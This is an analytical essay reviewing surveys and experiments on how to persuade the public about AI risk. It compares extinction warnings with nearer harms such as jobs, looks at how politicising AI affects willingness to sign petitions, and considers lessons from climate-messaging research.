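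Comparing only Altman, an executive, with Hinton, a scientist, would not be enough, because any difference in how well they persuade might come from the two men personally rather than their jobs. Hovland and Weiss (1951) dealt with a similar problem by using four topics and eight sources. They wrote two opposing versions of the message on each topic and attributed each version to a trustworthy source for some readers and an untrustworthy one for others. An AI experiment could draw each participant's speaker at random from several executives or several scientists.

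With six groups, the experiment would need about 2,360 people to detect a gap of 0.20 standard deviations between any two of them, or 9,420 to detect a gap of 0.10. The larger version could also check whether liberals and conservatives really respond differently. Suppose that executives are 0.20 standard deviations less persuasive than scientists among conservatives, and equally persuasive among liberals. To detect that interaction, researchers would need this many people for each combination of speaker and ideology:

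n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.20² = 784

The larger version has about 1,570 people per group, so an even split between liberals and conservatives would just about provide this.

Researchers should ask people whether they thought the speaker gained or lost by giving the warning, but only after measuring their views on AI. Asking earlier could create the suspicion that the experiment is meant to measure.

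To find out why the second Engagious script did better, researchers could run an experiment with four groups. Two groups would read a general warning, one from an executive and the other from a journalist, and the other two would read about the Hugging Face breach from the same two sources. Engagious was right to emphasise the incident if the account of the breach is equally persuasive from both. If it is much more persuasive from the journalist, the use of executives was part of the reason the first script did worse.

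Either experiment would now recruit people who have probably heard such warnings before. After a year in which one resignation post drew more than 110 million views, many members of the control group will already have an opinion about whether AI companies' warnings are sincere or a form of marketing. Either experiment would therefore measure the effect of one more warning from a developer, which could be much smaller than the effect of the first one in 2023.

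## Extinction or nearer harms: what moves people to act

Anyone who warns about AI also has to choose which danger to warn about. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that over the past decade wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and that AI safety advocates are now making social media videos for everyone else. Since most people can't write rules as officials can, and can mostly only put pressure on those officials, campaigners want to know which warnings would not just worry people but lead them to sign a petition, contact a representative or join a protest.

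An American survey and a British trial have compared how well extinction and nearer harms move people to act. Extinction came last in both. The studies differ on how well warnings about jobs work, and neither result means that extinction warnings put people off.

### Choosing the most compelling message

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans from five online panels on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

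The name for this technique is maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Here is a small invented example, in which 100 people all see the same four messages:

| Message about | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing jobs to AI | 45 | 10 | +0.35 |
| Harm to children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| AI-designed weapons | 12 | 30 | −0.18 |
| Human extinction | 8 | 45 | −0.37 |

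A message's score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of people who saw it. Researchers often fit a more elaborate statistical model to the same choices.

The main advantage of MaxDiff is that people can't give everything the highest rating. Preventing human extinction fell to sixth place when Americans had to rank it against other issues, and MaxDiff has respondents make that kind of comparison 15 times.

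The disadvantage is that the scores don't measure how strong the messages are in absolute terms. They always add up to zero, because each person gives one "most" and one "least". The table would look the same whether all four messages could bring crowds out to protest or none could persuade anyone to act. A message can also score low without being much weaker than the others. If almost everyone finds the extinction message slightly less compelling than the other three, it will come last almost every time and score close to −1.

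MaxDiff also can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind. Every respondent saw messages, so there was no control group, and respondents only had to choose among them. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. But choosing a slogan is at best a prediction of your own behaviour, which people are not very good at predicting.

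### What the rankings showed

Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well and varied least from one message to the next. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. People more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and those about existential risk did worst.

The overall order is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, because each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 people × 60 messages each ÷ 18). But three messages are too few to represent everything a campaigner might say about a theme. One of the mental health messages, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the score for the whole theme. Without it, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as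 best and worst about equally often. Different extinction messages might also have done better, although they would have needed a larger improvement to catch up.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". If that age group made up about 12% of the sample, as it does of American adults, the fourth place reflects the choices of roughly 130 people, so it would be rash to base a youth campaign on it. The result does fit a broader pattern in the survey, where younger adults were more receptive to abstract themes. For example, people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality.

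The messages about weapons of mass destruction also warned of catastrophe, yet they did better than the extinction messages, and they did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that the state of global security helped, and they point out that the survey ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack. Even so, these respondents were evidently not indifferent to mass death, and they may have found it easier to take seriously when the message named a weapon.

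### A trial of willingness to act

In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, published a preregistered trial of 3,467 British adults. It randomly assigned people to read about AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. This is a better way to study persuasion than MaxDiff because participants don't have to judge which subject is more compelling. If one group reads about job losses and another about extinction, researchers can compare how willing each group is to act.

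The organisation had described the idea in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. It planned to divide respondents between eight conditions, testing harms such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It would measure outcomes including both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. It is tempting to read the last figure as meaning that 14% of people would act on an extinction warning, but it is a relative position and not a percentage of people. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers set the strongest harm at 100 and placed the others in relation to it:

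index = 100 × (result for this harm − zero point) ÷ (result for the strongest harm − zero point)

The meaning of a 14 therefore depends on what counts as zero. Extinction was the weakest harm and still scored above zero, so the zero point must be something other than the weakest harm. Suppose that it stands for people who read nothing, and that the result is the share who sign a petition. Two very different sets of invented results would then give the same index:

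| What people read | Share signing, first case | Share signing, second case | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.00% | 20.00% | 0 |
| Extinction | 21.40% | 20.14% | 14 |
| Job loss | 25.80% | 20.58% | 58 |
| Environmental harm | 30.00% | 21.00% | 100 |

In the first case, a campaigner who switches from extinction to environmental harm gains 86 signatures for every 1,000 readers, which would be well worth having, but in the second the gain is only about nine. We can't tell from the index alone which case is closer to the truth.

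Zero on the index is more likely to mean some kind of baseline than a complete unwillingness to act. In that case, extinction warnings would have had a small positive effect. If zero meant that nobody was willing to do anything, people who read about extinction would have been only a seventh as willing to act as people who read about environmental harm, and one short text is unlikely to make that much difference.

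By the end of the trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition calling for AI regulation. Signing is a behavioural outcome, so it is better evidence than a promise to act, and the more effort it takes, the stronger the evidence. A strict test counts only people who go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and click to sign, which takes more effort than ticking a box at the end of a paid survey.

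The overall signing rate doesn't show which harm moved people, or whether any of them did. As Social Change Lab's proposal notes, polls consistently find majorities in favour of stronger regulation, so many participants would probably have signed without reading anything. The useful number is the difference in signing rates between groups, and this is hard to measure precisely. If the trial kept to eight equal groups, each had about 433 people. With around 26% signing, the margin of error for the gap between any two groups would be:

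1.96 × √(2 × 0.26 × 0.74 ÷ 433) ≈ 0.058

A gap of less than about 6 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Eight groups also give 28 possible pairs to compare, and some groups ranked next to each other would probably swap places if someone repeated the trial. The top and bottom of the ranking are more reliable than the order in between.

### Concern, anger and action

The trial's most useful lesson may be that the harms people worry about most are not always the ones they are willing to act on. Safe to Say, a company that tests campaign messages, calls this the critical finding in *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how*. Environmental harm topped the index of willingness to act, although AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports Social Change Lab's finding on concern and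 infers from it that warfare is the most likely to prompt protest, which the index does not support.

People might worry about one harm but act on another, perhaps because they act when they can see something to do. Someone frightened of autonomous weapons may have no idea how to stop an army from using them, whereas someone annoyed about a data centre's water use can go to a planning meeting.

Anger was the only emotion in the trial that predicted action. This correlation doesn't show that campaigners would get more people to act by making them angry, because the trial randomised what people read, not how angry they were. Existing resentment of technology companies may make some people both angry about any text on AI and willing to sign any petition against the companies. Or the environmental text may have made people angry and, separately, given them a clearer idea of what to demand.

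An experiment could test this by giving everyone a text about the same harm and changing only whether it blames someone. If the version that blames someone makes people angrier and produces more signatures, anger becomes a much more convincing explanation. This matters for extinction warnings because they often describe a disaster nobody intends, which is more likely to leave people scared or sad than angry. An extinction warning that blamed particular companies, as Jacob Coxon's resignation post did, might move more people to act.

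The trial also linked action to current harms and to concern for other people. Again, it is difficult to know which feature moves people to act. Environmental harm is more immediate than extinction, but it is also more certain, more familiar and easier to blame on a company. With only a handful of harms to compare, any of these differences could explain the ranking about equally well.

### Why did jobs come first in America and not in Britain?

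Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that jobs and children have the most potential to mobilise people, but job loss scored only 58 out of 100 in Social Change Lab's trial. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the six themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' American survey didn't include environmental harm. Jobs may have come first partly because this strongest competing theme was missing. In both studies, jobs did much better than extinction.

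The difference between choosing a message and acting on it probably matters too. Trippenbach and colleagues also ran focus groups, in which people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position. Someone who thinks this way could pick a jobs message as the most compelling in every question and still see no reason to sign a petition. The focus groups are therefore a reason to doubt that jobs messages are the best way to get people to act, even in the United States.

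The petition may have suited some harms better than others. It called for AI regulation, which is an obvious response to an environmental problem. People who fear for their jobs might prefer higher unemployment benefits, stronger unions or a tax on automation, and a petition for one of those might have produced a different ranking.

The two studies also differed in place and time. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living in the United States made job losses feel immediate. The British trial came out five months later, when AI was in the news for other reasons. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network, British residents were campaigning against data centres in early 2026, and there was a global outcry after Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, published sexualised deepfake images. If current news can change the rankings, campaigners shouldn't rely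 on either one for long.

Researchers could test how much the method matters by using both methods on one sample. They would randomly assign each person one message to read, offer them a petition, and then ask them to do the MaxDiff exercise with all the messages. If jobs ranked first in the MaxDiff exercise but not in the petition test, the country and the news could not explain the difference. The petition has to come before the exercise because people who have already compared 18 messages can't give a fresh reaction to one.

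### Is extinction too frightening, or too hard to picture?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why extinction warnings do badly. Reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The team acknowledges that it is borrowing these ideas from other fields and has no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

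The explanation that people turn away from messages about death is the least convincing, because the paper's best example of public interest is also about death. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low, even after the May 2023 statement. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more sharply in August 2025, after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. The weapons messages were also about people dying, and they did better than the extinction messages.

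The third explanation fits these facts better. Parents can imagine losing a child, but nobody has experienced human extinction. The researchers say that search data are only a rough guide, and people may have looked up regulation because reports about the family's lawsuit mentioned it. But if extinction moves people less because they can't picture it, a more vivid warning might help.

In an experiment led by an honours student, researchers recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia through Prolific. Each person read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had two versions, one about a single victim and one that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep features such as length and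 tone consistent. They asked people how concerned they were about AI risks before and after reading.

Concern rose after both kinds of story, but significantly more after stories about one victim. Psychologists studying charity have also found that people often feel more for one person in need than for many, which they call the identifiable victim effect.

The experiment's comparison between the two versions is solid, but the rise after both kinds of story is weaker evidence because it was measured before and after reading, without a control group. "Significantly larger" may also mean only slightly larger. If about 900 people read each version, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as 0.13 standard deviations.

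Readers rated the victim stories as more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the extra concern. The analysis has the same weakness as the indirect effects in the consensus-message studies, because people may well call a story vivid because it alarmed them.

Extinction warnings have no victim to write about, because they concern billions of people and a disaster that hasn't happened. But the most compelling story in the experiment was an invented one about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed, while the others were based on real news reports. A story about the future can apparently be as compelling as one about real events if it shows what would happen to one person. However, this was only one story, and readers can imagine a poisoning much more easily than the end of humanity.

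The experiment measured concern, not action, so we don't know whether the victim stories would have produced more signatures. In the American survey, plain statements of risk about jobs and children did better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling". This may not contradict the experiment, because a "story" in that survey was a single sentence, like the one about the AI therapist, which is too short for a reader to get to know anyone. Appeals to consensus also did worse than plain statements of risk on those two themes, which is a small reason for caution about building a campaign around expert agreement.

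### The case for leading with nearer harms

Both research teams want the public to mobilise. Trippenbach and a co-author work at the Seismic Foundation, which the Inquirer describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, and the paper is openly a search for ways to create public demand for regulation. Social Change Lab told potential donors that AI safety campaigners could use its findings immediately, and it planned to advise at least two large advocacy organisations. Its founder worked extensively with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion, and its recent funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, so a sceptic might question a trial in which environmental harm came first. Preregistration gives some protection against bias, but it can't guarantee that the researchers wrote equally good texts about every harm.

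Neither team dismisses worries about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues want rules that would reduce catastrophic risks, and see nearer harms as the way to get them. For instance, outrage about chatbots and suicide could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use those rules against larger dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one agenda.

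A campaign on nearer harms can also recruit people who think the extinction arguments are wrong. One reader who commented on *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay in favour of this strategy, was willing to join a movement that dealt with AI's visible harms. The reader refused to join one devoted only to extinction and thought it would help AI companies with their marketing. This is only one commenter, but most experiments on extinction warnings would miss such people because they measure beliefs and not which movements people would join.

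The essay contrasts about 300 people at a march against extinction risk with the hundreds of thousands organising against local data centres. The difference in message doesn't explain all of this gap. People who live near a proposed data centre also have their own water and electricity bills to think about, and a specific decision they can stop. Many of them may have no opinion about AI.

### Would the support carry over?

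Support for action on nearer harms may never lead to policies that reduce catastrophic risk. A government can satisfy people who are angry about children using chatbots by setting an age limit, and a company facing anger about a data centre can build it somewhere else. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions", and present the environmental comparison as a rule of thumb, not a prediction. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab described resistance to AI as scattered and local, and noted that these protests had not joined up as the climate movement's did.

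The essay's best example of a narrow worry that grew into something larger is Britain's Online Safety Act. Concern for child safety won the law support from several parties, and ministers have kept adding to it, announcing in early 2026 that they would extend it to AI chatbots. The act shows that a law can expand well beyond its original purpose, but it has expanded only from one set of nearer harms to another. Nothing in that expansion would stop a company from training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The essay's author admits that the step from narrow harms to rules for the most advanced models is unproven.

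A fairly simple experiment could test Trippenbach and colleagues' strategy. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about a nearer harm from AI, extinction or a topic unrelated to AI, then offer everyone two petitions in random order. One would ask for limits on children's use of chatbots, and the other for independent testing of the most powerful models for catastrophic risks. If people who read about the nearer harm signed the second petition at least as often as those who read about extinction, the strategy would look much stronger. If they signed only the first, campaigners would be building support for something other than what they want. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 25% to 30%, the experiment would need about 1,250 people in each group, or 3,750 in total.

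A campaigner who talks about jobs in public and extinction in private also risks losing trust, because they may look manipulative when people find out. The risk is smaller for someone who really cares about both. Nobody seems to have tested how audiences react.

### A low rank is not a backfire

Trippenbach and colleagues go further than their data when they write that trying to build a movement around catastrophic risks could be "difficult, or even counterproductive". A message backfires if it makes people less willing to act than if they had seen nothing. The MaxDiff survey had no group that saw nothing, so it can't show a backfire. The British index could show one only if its zero point is a group that read nothing, and in that case extinction's score of 14 would mean that the warning helped a little.

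The experiments with control groups point the other way. The Oxford articles raised support for regulation, and Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of distraction. Campaigners have good reason to choose something other than extinction if they have room for only one message, but they can include it among several.

Climate activists have usually combined the two. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes how they made a global problem easier to grasp by tying long-term risk to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told the publication that one of the main lessons from the climate movement was to use a variety of strategies and tactics. The script Engagious recommends similarly starts with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moves to a real incident and finally to future catastrophe.

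An average can also hide the people who matter most to a movement. Suppose a message about jobs makes 100 people in every 1,000 sign a petition, while a message about extinction makes only 20 sign but persuades two of them to devote their careers to the problem. The jobs message would score higher in a survey, but the extinction message might still do more for the movement. Trippenbach and colleagues note that existing AI safety campaigners were themselves "moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger", and regard them as unusual. They probably are, but a campaign may need only a few such people if it is recruiting staff rather than trying to draw a crowd.

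The same goes for politicians. ControlAI, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligent AI, persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly, with only three full-time staff according to the essay. For a legislator, an hour with an informed campaigner is very different from reading one sentence in an online survey.

Some people who worry about AI oppose building a mass movement. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues against the growing view that campaigners should make AI safety a prominent public issue and organise voters to press for it. Trippenbach and colleagues also advise against a popular movement narrowly focused on AI safety, but they insist that some form of public mobilisation is necessary.

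Recent state laws cast some doubt on that. In 2025 California passed SB 53, which requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed in December 2025, and Illinois added yearly independent audits in July 2026. No mass movement against extinction had formed by then. California also passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session, so pressure over nearer harms may have helped, but it is hard to tell how much. None of the three laws requires an independent evaluation before a company releases a model, and it may take more public pressure to get one.

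## What happens when AI is presented as a party-political issue

If campaigners build public pressure for stricter AI laws, politicians will start giving speeches about AI, and those speeches might discourage people from acting. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy. They concluded that "politicizing" AI makes people less willing to act.

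The experiment was about automation and jobs, and none of its messages mentioned catastrophe. It also didn't name a party, so it can show how people react when a politician talks about AI, but not when one party takes up the issue and the other opposes it.

### Three speeches by an invented politician

The researchers recruited people through Cint, a company that supplies survey respondents, between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to read one of three short speeches or no speech. They introduced each speech as a "political statement" on a hot topic, and invented the speaker so that nobody would mistake the words for a real leader's.

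The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and benefits concentrated among "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the future uncertain, gave both predictions and promised both kinds of policy.

Before they could continue, readers had to pick, from a list of five, the two correct descriptions of the speech they had read. The 3,304 people in the control group saw no speech and took no test.

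Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI, chose from nine policies, and decided whether to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. Each petition repeated the message of one speech.

The researchers tested knowledge only before the speeches, so the experiment can't show whether people learned anything from them. In the control group, 24% knew that chatbots such as ChatGPT work by predicting patterns, and 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Afterwards, the researchers asked people how likely they were to lose their own job to automation or AI within five years, and the speeches made no significant difference to their answers.

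### Demand for policy and willingness to sign

Among people who read no speech, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how much each speech changed those figures, in percentage points. The margin of error is about 2.5 points for the full sample and 4 to 4.5 points for each country.

| Sample | Outcome | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
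|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Wants intervention | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| All | Willing to sign | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| United States | Wants intervention | −5.7 | +2.8 | +6.3 |
| United States | Willing to sign | −5.1 | −5.1 | +2.4 |
| Germany | Wants intervention | −2.4 | +0.3 | +2.7 |
| Germany | Willing to sign | −1.4 | −2.2 | +1.2 |
| Italy | Wants intervention | +0.4 | +8.5 | +10.8 |
| Italy | Willing to sign | −1.9 | −3.0 | −0.7 |

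The pessimistic speech clearly raised demand for intervention. It also made people 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. The small fall in demand after the optimistic speech is less certain, with a p-value of 0.033 after adjusting for respondents' characteristics but 0.095 in a simpler test.

Support for intervention did not closely match support for particular policies. For example, all three speeches slightly raised support for redistribution, including the one that said AI would make everyone better off.

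The falls in willingness to sign were significant only in the United States, but this doesn't mean that Americans reacted differently. After the optimistic speech, the American and German falls differed by 3.7 points, with a margin of error of 6. Battiston and colleagues report no significant differences between countries, although after the pessimistic speech Italians' demand for intervention rose 8.1 points more than Germans', which exceeds the margin of error of about 6. They also found no significant differences between left-wing, centrist and right-wing respondents, but they don't report separate effects for supporters of each party.

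The claim in the paper's title, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", therefore fits only two of the three speeches. It does not fit the pessimistic speech, which most resembles a warning. Among respondents over 65, that speech raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points, but this could be chance, since they were one of about a dozen subgroups.

### What the real signatures can show

At the end of the survey, people who had chosen a petition got a link to it on Change.org. About 43% of the whole sample had said they would sign, but only 320 people (2.8% of the sample) did, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would.

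A signature is the stronger evidence because people had to make the extra effort to follow the link and sign publicly. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition in each country so that nobody would worry about being identified as an early signer.

The people who signed also differed from those who said they would. The balanced petition got 52% of real signatures, the pessimistic one 36% and the optimistic one 12%, although people in the control group had said they were about equally willing to sign the balanced and pessimistic petitions.

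However, the claim about mobilisation rests on what people said they would do, because the real signatures don't show that any speech reduced signing. The researchers' preregistration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), included a plan to match signatures to questionnaires by their timing, but they report that they couldn't trace signatures back to the speeches.

Matching wouldn't have settled the question. A 3-point fall from 45% is a relative fall of about 7%. If real signing fell by the same proportion, it would go from 2.8% to 2.6%, and an experiment would need more than 100,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

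### Why the speeches might have put people off

Battiston and colleagues think the speeches moved people towards the middle and didn't rally either side. The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the other two speeches raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had given no clear opinion beforehand. If they are right, a party that takes a strong line on AI wins over a few opponents but doesn't get its own supporters to act, so it makes sense that party leaders say little about it.

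Some of this pattern would appear even if the speeches had no effect on people's loyalties. Someone who already worries about job losses can't become much more worried, so a pessimistic speech will mostly change optimists' views. The researchers also report that speeches made people more likely to choose the balanced petition, but this is true only among those willing to sign. Among all participants, the share choosing it rose by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant.

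Dislike of a particular politician can't explain the falls, because the speeches didn't name one. General distrust of politicians is also a weak explanation, since it should have made the pessimistic speech less persuasive too. Perceived bias in the survey is unlikely to be the cause, as 83.8% of people said it had no political slant and the rest split evenly between left and right. Low interest in signing isn't the problem either, because at 45% it had plenty of room to rise or fall.

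The comprehension test is a more serious worry. The researchers planned for four equal groups, but the three speech groups ended up 16% to 20% smaller than the control group, partly because people gave up at the test. Those who gave up probably included many who were clicking through without reading. Three of the four answers to the petition question were a "yes", so a person who clicks at random agrees to sign 75% of the time. Suppose that one in ten people in the control group did this. Without them, the share willing to sign would be:

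(0.45 − 0.10 × 0.75) ÷ 0.90 ≈ 0.417

That is a fall of 3.3 points, about the size of the reported effect, with no change in anyone's mind.

To check for this kind of problem, the researchers reweighted the groups to match on age, gender, education, income and employment, and the results became slightly stronger. But people who match on these traits can still differ in how carefully they take a survey. When the researchers excluded readers who had made several mistakes on the test, the falls roughly doubled, which they took as a sign that the true effects may be larger.

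The control group had no test to fail, so this filter removed careless people only from the speech groups, which may itself have shifted the results. If the filter had simply uncovered stronger effects, the small rise in signing after the pessimistic speech should have grown, but it became a fall of 1.6 points. All three results moved towards less signing by similar amounts, as would happen if the filter removed random clickers. However, removing the 541 people who failed a separate attention question made the falls slightly smaller, and careless clicking can't explain why the optimistic speech mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition.

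Comparing the speeches with each other avoids most of the difficulty, because all three groups took a test. The pessimistic speech left people 3.8 points more willing to sign than the optimistic one and 4.3 points more willing than the balanced one, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points in both cases. This is the experiment's firmest result on mobilisation, and it concerns the effect of the speeches' content. All three speeches were equally political, so comparing them can't show what effect the politics had. To test that, the researchers would have needed to attribute the same texts to someone other than a politician, such as an economist.

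### What a party label might add

Research on other subjects shows how to test a real party cue, which is information about where a party stands. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied which American parties backed a hypothetical free trade agreement. Support fell significantly when people learned that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it.

Two studies of AI have come closer to testing this than Battiston and colleagues did, but neither used extinction warnings. Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, designed an experiment that randomly varied both the source and the content of messages about racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment in which Americans were told about deceptive uses of AI by either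 Democratic or Republican candidates and asked whether they would support halting AI development. That experiment varied which party's candidates used AI deceptively, rather than which party delivered the message.

A Politico poll suggests that party cues can shift opinion on at least one AI issue. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that views of data centres swing when people associate the projects with President Trump. Data centres are a local planning matter and Trump is an unusually divisive figure, so a warning from a little-known senator might have much less effect. The Institute for Family Studies' survey *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* found that voters agreed more with Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley, who called AI a threat, than with the AI investor Marc Andreessen, who praised it. Each man's statement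 was different, so the statements alone may explain the result.

Party cues may also matter more now than they did in October 2024. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in three states. They attribute the early cooperation on AI partly to neither party having an established position. Among the public, Democrats and Republicans rated AI companies about equally in 2024, but by May 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive, according to The Washington Times (2026).

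*New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, who found that beliefs about AI's economic effects already line up with party preferences. They think politicians could easily exploit this, which is nearly the opposite of what Battiston and colleagues concluded. The survey shows that a division exists, but not that a speech would lead people to act on it.

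Support for AI regulation still crosses party lines. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey from June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Illinois legislators passed an AI bill in 2026 with nearly unanimous support, despite opposition from Trump (Fortune, 2026). A campaign that became identified with the Democrats could put this Republican support at risk.

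### From jobs to catastrophe

The gap between promising to sign a petition and signing it probably exists for extinction warnings too, because it doesn't depend on the petition's subject. Anyone who measures only intentions is likely to overestimate how many people a warning will move to act.

The balanced speech raised demand for intervention but left people less willing to sign than the pessimistic speech did. Counterarguments also seemed to weaken the warnings in the AI Impacts poll. A politician who presents extinction as one possibility among several may therefore persuade people that the government should act without persuading them to act themselves.

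The pessimistic speech did not raise willingness above the control group's level, but this result is a poorer guide to the effect of warnings about extinction. Most people already expected AI to destroy jobs, so the speech gave them little new information. Far fewer have a settled view on extinction, so a warning about it could change more minds, though it could also more easily seem absurd.

The finding that speeches reduced polarisation is the least likely to transfer to warnings about extinction. The researchers measured polarisation by multiplying the share of people who chose the optimistic petition by the share who chose the pessimistic one, then multiplying by four. This measure suits an argument about jobs, in which some people expect to gain from automation and others expect to lose. Nobody gains from extinction, so the political argument would be about whether the danger is real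 and what people should give up to prevent it. Party loyalty could affect both judgements, as it has on climate change.

To test this, researchers could attribute the same extinction warning to a Democrat, a Republican, both, or a speaker with no party, and give every group the same comprehension test. If 45% of people were willing to sign a petition after the non-party version, researchers would need about 4,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-percentage-point fall. They would need considerably more to tell whether the fall came from the other party's voters.

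## What climate experiments found about messengers and framing

Climate researchers have already run experiments that attribute the same warning to Republicans, Democrats, generals or scientists, and they have tested many wordings. People may react differently to warnings about AI, but the climate results give some idea of how persuasive a single message can be.

### Speakers who surprise their audience

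Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, ran a survey experiment in which people read different sources' corrections of false claims. People of every political affiliation were more likely to believe the facts when Republicans stated them, and Republicans were more persuasive than scientists, according to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*.

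In *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?*, Benegal and Scruggs suggest that this may be because the stance is rare among Republicans and politically risky. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, lost his party's primary in 2010 after calling for action on climate change. Like the criminal who argued for stronger courts, he seemed to be speaking against his own interest.

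Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, varied the speaker and the argument. In July 2018 they randomly assigned 1,850 Americans to ten groups of about 185. Five groups read that climate change threatened the environment through coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. The other five read that it threatened national security, because migration and conflict over land or water could lead to war. Each text attributed the warning to climate scientists, military leaders, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or "some groups".

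Attributing the text to military leaders made people more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, whichever text they read, but not more likely to see it as a threat to the environment. Among Republicans who read the environmental text, attributing it to Republican leaders rather than "some groups" raised belief in the environmental threat by 0.50 points on a five-point scale. Citing Democratic leaders made Republicans more likely to call human-caused climate change a hoax.

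Surprisingly, when the national security warning came from scientists, people were less convinced that climate change was happening, and less supportive of clean energy laws, than when it came from "some groups". Perhaps readers didn't think climate scientists were experts on war. If so, an AI researcher might be more convincing about how AI systems behave than about how they would affect international security.

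However, many of these results could be due to chance. Bolsen and colleagues measured seven opinions, and their tables compare four named speakers with "some groups" for two texts and two parties, which makes 112 comparisons. They mark a result with an asterisk if its one-tailed p-value is below 0.10. Because they do this for effects in either direction, about one comparison in five, or 22 in total, would get an asterisk even if the speaker never mattered. The tables contain 24 asterisks.

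The finding about military leaders and national security is more believable than most because the estimate is positive for both parties and both texts. The results for Republican readers are much less reliable. With about 55 Republicans per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting only differences of at least 0.53 standard deviations. Republican leaders raised Republicans' belief in a scientific consensus by about as much as scientists did (0.60 and 0.54 points on a seven-point scale), which doesn't fit Benegal and Scruggs's result very well. Another research team reported only small benefits in *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions* (2021).

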